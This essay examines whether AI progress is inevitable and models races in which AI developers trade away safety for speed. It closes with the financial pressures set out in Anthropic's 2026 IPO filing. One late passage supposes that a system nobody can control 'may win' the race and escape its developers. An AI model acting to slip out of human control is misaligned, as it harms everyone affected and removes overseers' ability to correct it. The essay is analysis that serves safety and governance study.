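Simultaneous inventions can be common even when the date of an invention depends entirely on total effort. Suppose ten teams are working on something that has just become possible. Each would need ten years on average if it worked alone, and is as likely to succeed in one month as in any other. The first success then comes after one year on average, and there is a 59 per cent chance that a second team succeeds within another year, so simultaneous invention is the usual result. If one team gives up, the average wait for the first success grows by only about 40 days. If all ten work at half the speed, the wait doubles to two years.

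Real inventors are also less independent than the cases suggest. Hall and Héroult could draw on the same published chemistry, and Whittle and von Ohain both lived in countries that were rearming. A change in what people knew or wanted could have delayed both inventors in each pair. Lists of simultaneous inventions leave out whatever people could have invented at the time but didn't.

### Mechanize's argument

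Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. They apply determinism to AI in five steps:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, in an order that nobody designed.
2. Once its prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention.
3. Societies that had no contact with each other still developed similar technologies, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
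4. People can refuse a technology that has a good substitute, but not one that offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else provides.
5. AI that replaces workers entirely offers that kind of advantage, because a tool that merely helps workers is limited by how many workers there are.

They conclude that full automation will come, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it. They also think automation is desirable, mainly for its medical and economic benefits, and they end by inviting software engineers to join the company. They have an obvious interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

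For the second step, Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years later. That is a short delay in the history of technology but a long one in AI. At the recent rate, Epoch's index rises in two years by more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. "Soon" therefore allows large differences in pace. The date when enough chips existed wasn't fixed either, since it depended on how much people had invested in making them.

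The fourth step is meant to explain why some restrictions work. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectricity, whereas several built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. Catholic monarchies failed to control printing, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, and the US government failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, objects that this step narrows the original claim, which was about technology in general, and makes it impossible to disprove. Whenever a society does without some technology, a determinist can say its advantage wasn't decisive.

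The objection is fair, but a determinist could answer it by naming the decisive technologies in advance, as Mechanize's founders do for AI. Human cloning is harder for them to explain. They accept that it appears to be a real exception, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that one generation of restraint is little evidence. Even so, a generation is a long time for the question of pace. It is longer than the 17-year delay that came out best in the earlier example when each year of waiting meant a 0.1 per cent loss. Some controls have lasted much longer. China, for example, kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries.

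Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that barriers will "only delay the inevitable". They thus concede that barriers can change the pace of AI development, though the delay may be unimportant to someone asking only whether AI must come.

### Societies that took other paths

The third step uses evidence from history before global trade, especially the Aztecs. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, a bureaucracy and a professional army in a society that had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Mechanize's founders also list the wheel as one of several inventions that distant civilizations made independently.

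Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built paved causeways, one of them more than 60 miles long, and still had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He also gives examples of lost knowledge, such as the geared device for tracking the heavens that the ancient Greeks built in the second century BC. Nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

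A determinist might exclude ancient and isolated societies as a poor guide to modern ones, but Matthijs Maas (2026), in *No True Scotland*, finds most of the reasons people give for excluding them arbitrary. Some people count only societies with monuments, armies and roads. But if a civilization is by definition a society with certain technologies, it is circular to say that all civilizations arrived at them. Others count only societies that produced lasting art, treated their people well or outlived their rivals. Each of these tests excludes important technology for reasons that have little to do with how technology develops.

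The surviving evidence is also selective. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers, 400 to 700 feet tall, in what is now Peshawar. They burned down completely after lightning strikes, while stone buildings elsewhere survived. Because some kinds of technology leave more remains than others, past societies may look more alike to archaeologists than they were.

Maas takes more seriously the test of whether a society contributed to the industrial revolution. This is close to Heilbroner's view that technology became more predictable under capitalism. But scholars disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. If the cause was cheap coal, the choices that mattered were about mining. If it was the exchange of ideas, they were about printing. If it was a long enough period without war or invasion, many societies may have been on a workable path but been unlucky. Maas would count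 evidence from any society and weigh each case, while accepting that recent and similar societies usually provide stronger evidence.

His rule weakens the claim that all societies converge. Cahokia, for example, became a large and powerful hierarchical society in North America without writing. The rule does less to weaken the claim that AI developers converge, because they read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and sell to the same customers. To argue that they will converge, a determinist must explain why societies in contact with each other would do so when isolated ones often don't.

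### Selection by competition

In 2015, before he joined Google DeepMind, where he now directs frontier safety and governance, Allan Dafoe proposed that competition can push societies to adopt technologies they don't want. Societies respond to a new technology in different ways, and some use it to become richer or stronger. Those societies put pressure on the rest, which either adopt the technology too or lose resources to the adopters. Over time, most of the surviving societies use it, including many that didn't want to. The theory doesn't assume that technology has a will of its own or that people lack one. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe cited the old saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

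Dafoe thinks people have real choices about technology over years, but competition removes many of those choices over centuries. This can reconcile two groups of scholars who seem to contradict each other. Those who study how people invented the bicycle or the aeroplane find competing designs, dead ends and inventors who didn't know what the result would look like. Those who study whole centuries find that transport gets faster, buildings get taller and societies use more energy.

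The larger the advantage a technology gives, the sooner a country that doesn't adopt it falls far behind. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one adopts a technology that makes its economy grow by 1 per cent a year relative to the other's. Its economy will be twice as large as the other's after 70 years. If the advantage is 10 per cent a year, as in Jones's simplest model, this will take just over seven years. Even then, a country that waited two years before adopting would face a rival only 21 per cent larger. The calculation would understate the risk of waiting if AI gave a sudden military advantage, or if recursive self-improvement made the leader's growth rate climb year after year.

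Selection is weak when one of its steps fails. If every society holds back, nobody gains an advantage that the others must match. The advantage may also be small or slow to arrive, or a substitute may provide most of it. Distance and closed borders can also protect a society. Japan shut out most foreign trade for more than two centuries and came under pressure to change only when American warships arrived in 1853. The Aztecs, who were similarly isolated, went without carts. Selection may also have been stronger in the past than it has to be, because rival states have rarely had an authority that could bind them all. If they became better at acting together, competition would force fewer of their decisions.

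*Technological Change and the International System* supports the theory statistically, using more than 90,000 observations of how fast countries adopted twenty technologies over two centuries. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more evenly among states, which made them compete more. Because the data measure adoption, they provide little direct evidence about when inventions occur. But they suggest that political conditions can change how fast technology spreads through the world, which would be odd if the order of inventions also fixed the speed.

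### Whether, in what form, and when

Determinists claim that a technology will come, that it will take a particular form, and that it will come at a particular time. Each claim needs separate evidence. Dafoe's mechanism supports the first claim, provided that the technology offers a large advantage and rivals remain free to pursue it. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to expect that somebody will eventually build very capable AI, if it is possible.

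The evidence that an invention's form is fixed in advance is weaker. Heilbroner quoted a writer who had counted 21 basically different ways of flying and four ways of making uranium explode, and took this clustering as a sign that invention follows a sequence. But the count also shows how many forms one technology can take. The route to a given end can vary too. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technological determinist, points out that Britain was always going to lose its empire. But Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

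The same essay uses Mechanize's image of the stream to argue against Mechanize. Water tends to run downhill, but much of it sits in lakes and glaciers far above the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Likewise, the Amish still live without much modern technology. The essay accepts that delay does harm, such as deaths that self-driving cars could have prevented. But it argues that speeding up leaves society less time to prepare, so people who hasten an inevitable technology are still responsible for the added risk.

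The best argument that timing is fixed comes from smooth trends. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe mentions Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in how many transistors fit on a chip, and the scaling laws that let AI developers predict how larger models will perform. Such trends can continue for years whatever any one person does. But a scaling law only relates a model's performance to the resources that go into it, so it can't be used to predict when anyone will pay for those resources. The trend in AI capability has also changed before, as in 2024.

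Deliberate effort can also bring a technology forward. Drago describes how governments and investors supported renewable energy before it could compete on price, as it now does. He argues similarly that decisions such as Google's to publish the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI's to release ChatGPT, brought general AI decades closer. That is probably an overestimate, because several groups had similar knowledge and could buy similar chips. Another group would probably have taken these steps within a few years, though even that delay would be a large change in pace.

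Drago also thinks Mechanize contradicts itself by recruiting people to build something inevitable. It doesn't, if "inevitable" means only that full automation will come some day. But a company that asks engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable" must believe their work affects the date. Even if AI were certain to be able to do every human job by 2100, society would have much less time to prepare if that happened in 2030 than if it happened in 2095.

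Drago sees scarce talent as a way to influence that date. By his account, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to add a reported $500 million before he accepted. If people that valuable left AI development, progress should slow. In the example of ten teams, one team's withdrawal delayed the invention by about 40 days, but that assumed its members stopped working on it. If they joined the other nine teams and were just as productive there, there would be no delay.

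## How a race leads developers to cut safety

Besides changing the date of an invention, as in the example of ten teams, rivals affect how carefully each team works, because precautions take time and another team may use that time to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety to give up, instead of only choosing whether to slow down or race as in the earlier two-player example. The model can therefore be used to calculate how dangerous the race becomes and what would make it safer.

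### The model

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone, whatever precautions the other teams took.

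A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as nobody causes a disaster, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 1, that is enough for the weakest possible team to tie with the strongest possible team taking full precautions. If μ is 10, it closes only a tenth of the gap between them, and skill usually decides the race.

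Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Every team faces the same problem, so in equilibrium all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because the project succeeds with probability *s*, and success is worth *e* more to a team when it is the winner. The gain is ε*se*/μ.
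- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now less safe by ε. The loss is ε/*n*.

No team wants to change its safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions and *s* is 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team wins half the time and half of those wins end in disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both had been fully safe, each would still have won half the time, for a payoff of 0.5. Both teams chose sensibly, but because they cut safety by the same amount, neither improved its chance of winning and both ended up worse off.

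Neither team can fix this alone. If one team returns to full safety while the other stays at 0.5, the safer team's chance of winning drops from one in two to one in eight, and its payoff halves to 0.125. The risk falls only to 44 per cent, because the less careful team now wins seven times out of eight.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams with more information. If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not anyone else's, strong teams can be more careful than weak ones. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best matters. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's safety, *s*. It would then get *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* before the second team has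 a reason to undercut it.

The table gives the results, with *k* standing for *en* − *e* + 1. No safety level can exceed 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) if μ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)*k*] if μ < *k*; otherwise *k*^*n*/[(*n* + 1)μ^*n*] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ < *e*; otherwise add (μ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*] |

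For teams that hate losing as much as they hate disaster (*e* = 1), the risks are:

| Teams | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's strength. With two teams and μ = 2, teams that know neither take no risks, because each has an even chance of winning and too much to lose. Weak teams start taking risks when they know their own strength, and if everyone's strength is public, a leader with a close rival also has to take risks to stay ahead. As skill becomes more important, the danger fades faster when teams know only their own strength, because it then arises only if every team is weak. When strengths are public, it arises whenever the top two teams are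 close.

Public information can still be safer than private information when teams care less about losing. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities. The risk is still zero if neither team knows either capability.

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, since a team that is unlikely to win loses little by making its own victory less safe. The exception is a race that depends mostly on skill and in which teams have private information. At *e* = 1 and μ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team rarely beats four others.

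Lower enmity always helps, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) calculated what would happen if the teams agreed in advance that the winner would give away part of its profits. Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 know each other's capabilities and pledge half the prize to good causes. If each values a dollar given away at 60 per cent of a dollar kept, their effective enmity falls to 0.625. By the paper's formulas, the risk falls from 67 to 49 per cent, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, even after the donations. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner with enough power might refuse to pay.

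### Luck and repeated rounds

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state whose score exceeds its rival's by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6, and 99 per cent when it is 50.

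A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Luck also changes the effect of information. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. Below that, discovering that they are far apart slows states down more than discovering that they are close speeds them up. Not knowing one's own capability is still at least as safe as knowing it.

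Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles, compared with its own 40. Better information might have prevented the American build-up before then. But the Americans had built more than 1,000 by 1965, so fear of being behind can't have been the only cause.

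They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, the race generally becomes riskier, because each state is exposed to the other's carelessness and benefits less from its own care.

AI developers also compete repeatedly, earning money from each model they release. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, with a small reward in each and a large prize at the end. Unsafe players move *s* times as fast as safe ones, but each risks a setback that wipes out its winnings. The probability of a setback is *p* for a player that is never safe. Players tend to copy whoever is doing better.

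When the prize is close and much larger than the rewards along the way, the results depend on two thresholds of risk. Two unsafe players finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones but lose their winnings with probability *p*. Both do better by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads unless *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour still spreads. Above 78 per cent, players choose safety without regulation.

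Han and colleagues find that, below 33 per cent, requiring safety would reduce welfare. That conclusion holds only for the players' welfare, since the model leaves out everyone else an unsafe system might harm.

When the prize is far away, steady rewards matter more and safe players usually do well. So believing that powerful AI is only a few years off could make developers less careful, even if they are wrong.

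*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate, *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what that knowledge can make safe, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race, or they can pace themselves, which means advancing together no faster than safety knowledge does.

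Pacing is worth at least as much to the two firms as racing if the effective rate of disaster is no lower than (1 − *g*)(α − β). Here *g* is the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Suppose racing together raises both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety advances at half of top speed. Then pacing is the better joint plan only if racing carries a risk of disaster of at least about 5 per cent a year. This threshold is high because the firms count only their own lost profits.

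Even above that threshold, the firms may not pace themselves. At low levels of danger they race, at middling levels either racing or pacing can be stable, and at high levels only pacing is stable. Faster progress on safety and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

More information makes the race safer when firms can watch each other and react. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, a firm that abandons a shared pace can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes abandoning it more tempting. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't respond to what they learn about each other's choices, so they can use information only to decide when to take risks. Today's AI developers are more like firms that can watch each other and react, so openness about unreleased models probably reduces the danger.

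### Spending safety on speed

In all these models, safety work puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports this in part, noting that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. But some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so developers can do it without losing ground. The models apply to precautions that customers don't notice or won't pay for.

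Safety research can encourage risk-taking, as Binder argued, and competition often strengthens the effect. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of this effect by Trager and four colleagues. In the model, a breakthrough makes systems safer at a given level of performance, but firms respond by building more powerful systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. Drivers who take more risks because they wear seat belts behave similarly, though they usually lose only part of the added safety.

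Modeling Cooperation suggests that small safety improvements help most when developers care little about safety, because these developers are already going as fast as they practically can and so can't respond to an improvement by speeding up. Developers who are holding back somewhat can respond that way, so only a large improvement is sure to make them safer.

### When one team cares more than the other

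Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but lowering just one team's enmity can make the race much safer. With two teams, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, the total risk is 50 per cent when both have *e* = 1. If one team instead doesn't mind losing at all, it is fully safe in the new equilibrium. Its rival raises its own safety from 0.5 to 0.82, because it now expects to win two times out of three and has more to lose from a disaster. The total risk falls to 12 per cent.

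Different people in the same competitive position can make the race far safer, but only if the rival expects them to be careful and adjusts. If the rival stays at a safety level of 0.5, the careful team minimises the total risk by choosing 0.83 rather than full safety, because that raises its chance of winning and its victory would be less dangerous than its rival's. The runner in Katja Grace's thin-ice comparison in TIME reasons the same way when he bets that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. The reasoning is valid here, but cutting safety from 1 to 0.83 lowers the total risk only from 43.8 to 42.6 per cent.

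That argument is also easy to abuse, since every developer can believe it is the careful one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related problem, the "Saviour's Trap", in which the player that invests more in safety has a better chance of a safe launch and therefore an extra reason to go first.

Teams can also differ in strength. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, if rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, that state waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in Stafford and colleagues' work, a wider gap makes the race safer when hostility is low but more dangerous when it is high.

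In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a race game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar race played by language models. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each. Unsafe moves raise the chance that a company loses everything it has earned. Only that company bears the loss, so the game can show how people respond to falling behind, but not whether they would hold back for fear of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

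### How much competition adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model the forces in an AI race. In the model, three companies each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes two numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both numbers are judgments, and Gan treats 75 per cent as the top of a range.

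| | Length of period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving first | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, set to suit the companies jointly | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |

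Two forces make the companies move faster than they would jointly like. Each wants to beat the others to the prize, and each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because its rivals bear the rest. Removing the prize for speed cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent. If Gan instead keeps the prize and makes each company count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33 per cent. Because the two forces multiply each other, removing the prize accounts for 91 per cent of the total reduction in risk if it is done first, but 39 per cent if it is done second.

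These results don't prove that competition sets the pace, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, as the scenario assumes. The calculation shows that for competition to explain that speed despite the danger, a company one year ahead would need 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning the prize. Executives who thought the risk was much lower, or who badly wanted the technology for its own sake, might go just as fast in a weaker contest.

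In these results, adding companies makes the race faster and riskier, in line with Armstrong and colleagues. This assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own danger, each may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Gan also finds that companies respond to better safety research by speeding up, which offsets part of the gain in safety. When research produces safety knowledge 25 per cent faster, the risk falls from 75 to 66 per cent. It would fall to 63 per cent if the companies didn't change speed. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of a twentieth, lowers the risk to about 54 per cent, which is still far higher than under a common limit on speed.

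More surprisingly, Gan finds that if every company published its capability research immediately and in full, nobody could get ahead, and the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams with public information learn how strong their rivals are but don't get their methods. Real companies would publish late and withhold some work, which would restore some of the competition. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, could also use the research.

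Restraint by one company is much less effective than a common rule. In a race between two companies, a small act of restraint by one always leads the other to slow down. With three companies, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each surviving company keeps, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up. The encouraging result for one careful company in a race of two may therefore not apply to a crowded industry.

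### When running is a losing move

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team can make its AI completely safe if it gives up enough speed. But if nobody knows how to control the system, the AI itself may win, as Grace warned, and even the most careful developer may lose by coming first. In TIME, she writes that the best move depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's precautions protect everyone, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, how much danger each additional runner adds, and how the others respond.

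*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of this argument for two states. It sets the benefit of winning safely at 1, and the harm from losing control of AI, *C*, can be larger than 1. In the model, a state that races takes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a state that pauses takes none.

In a simplified example, the states are equally strong, a state that races has a four-in-five chance of beating one that pauses, and losing safely is worth nothing.

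- If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Pausing is better when *C* is above 1.5.
- If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.15*C* and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better when *C* is above 7.5.

Both states race if they think catastrophe would be less than 1.5 times as bad as victory would be good. If the ratio is between 1.5 and 7.5, they are in an assurance game, in which each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 7.5, each pauses whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh found the same three-part pattern with a quite different model, which is some reason to think the pattern doesn't depend on the details of either model. Roussel and colleagues add a case in which the states are unequal, and the leader pauses for safety while the other races to overtake it.

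Decision-makers' choices depend on what they believe the cost to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing expert statements and opinion polls, but those are weak evidence of what governments believe. Two of the paper's authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The original model can also represent teams that fear catastrophe far more than losing, by giving them low enmity. If losing is worth nothing and *C* is 9, then *e* is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. With two teams, μ = 1 and public information, this greater fear lowers the risk from 67 to about 10 per cent, even though the rivals and the technology are the same.

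Grace goes further, saying that when individual incentives produce such a trap, the winning move is to leave, if possible. Armstrong and colleagues' model contains cases like this. Suppose two teams don't know their capabilities, *e* is 0.5, and μ is only 0.2, so risk-taking almost entirely determines who wins. Both teams choose a safety level of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.15. If one team quits, its payoff rises to 0.5, because the other has nobody to race and can take full precautions. With three teams, quitting raises a team's expected payoff only from 0.09 to 0.10, because the other two keep racing each other.

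## How money, investors and rivals press on AI companies

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that quits the race gives up only its chance of winning. An AI company that slows down can also lose customers and staff to rivals and disappoint shareholders who paid for growth, and it still owes money for computing power it doesn't use.

### How one model pays for the next

AI companies fund their progress through a loop. A better model brings in revenue, and that revenue and the expectation of more attract capital. Companies use the capital to buy computing power for the next model. Anthropic disclosed this loop in detail in October 2026, when it published its accounts to list its shares on the stock market. The annual and half-year figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the later ones from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO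 at US$83 a share* (2026).

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Audit required in a US prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | Yes |
| 2024 | $386 million | Yes |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Yes |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | No |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | No |
| Annual run rate at 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | No |

The last three figures are best treated as unaudited. The run rate is the roughest, because it scales up a recent period's revenue to a full year, assuming that sales will hold steady.

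More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers also react to how a company's models compare with its rivals'. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the fall partly to several unpopular Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's rival model, Astra, though he mentions that others blame the season.

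Cheaper alternatives make it more important to have the best model. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models (which anyone can download) handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem willing to pay a high price for the best model and use cheaper ones for the rest of their work. A company that falls behind therefore has to compete on price, and prices are falling sharply. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September.

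The best model doesn't stay the best for long. Epoch AI found that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. Some of those changes may be smaller than the benchmarks' margin of error, but Amodei thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

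Such short leads make any delay look risky, since six weeks is most of the time a company typically stays ahead. They also suggest that a company can survive falling behind, because only a few companies have competed for the lead and some must have lost and regained it several times.

Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October. If a six-week delay to a new model pushed that growth back by six weeks, the run rate would be roughly $14 billion lower at every later date than without the delay, for as long as growth continued at that pace. The loss could be smaller, because growth also depends on the supply of chips and on how fast firms adopt AI, and because October came just after the launch of a popular model. It could be larger if customers left and didn't come back.

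### Investors, suppliers and the bill for chips

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 and offered 956 million new ones, worth $79.4 billion before fees. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, more than 13 times its annual run rate. Investors who pay that much expect sales to keep rising quickly, but they can change their minds. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's valuation had already fallen from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by the October filing.

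Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of its stock, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. Anthropic plans to spend part of the proceeds on computing, so some of that money will probably return to the investors. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it computing power and resells its models, while also building competing ones.

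Anthropic has committed about $900.9 billion to computing power and infrastructure. About half of that, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). In the 12 months from 30 September 2026, $70.7 billion is due, about twice what Anthropic earned in the previous 12 months. Estimates based on the October filing were lower, from $417 billion to more than $800 billion, depending on which contracts people counted. Some of the contracts are easy to leave. From 2027, Anthropic can cancel a deal with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, but a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

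Anthropic's customers mostly pay according to how much they use, but many of its costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises the company's warning that slower growth could therefore strain its finances and make a default more likely.

Those contracts would still put pressure on Anthropic if every rival slowed down, so they aren't strictly competitive pressure. They result from Anthropic's own earlier decisions, but rivals probably influenced those, because developers have to book much of their capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use. A company that books too little may find that others have taken the rest.

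The contracts also oblige Anthropic to earn money, but not necessarily by training larger models. It could use the chips to serve more customers or do safety research instead. If only one company did this, it would soon lose customers to rivals with newer models. If every developer did, those customers would have no better models to switch to, so each company should lose much less business in a joint slowdown than by slowing down alone.

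At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover nearly two years of computing bills at the coming year's rate without any sales. A delay of a few weeks doesn't threaten its survival, but Anthropic could lose its position because some rivals are richer. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said in June that the company's lead could be short-lived, particularly as Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

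### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for investors, has 93 pages of risks. In a passage that Yeni Şafak quotes, the company wrote that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't hold themselves to similar limits. It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

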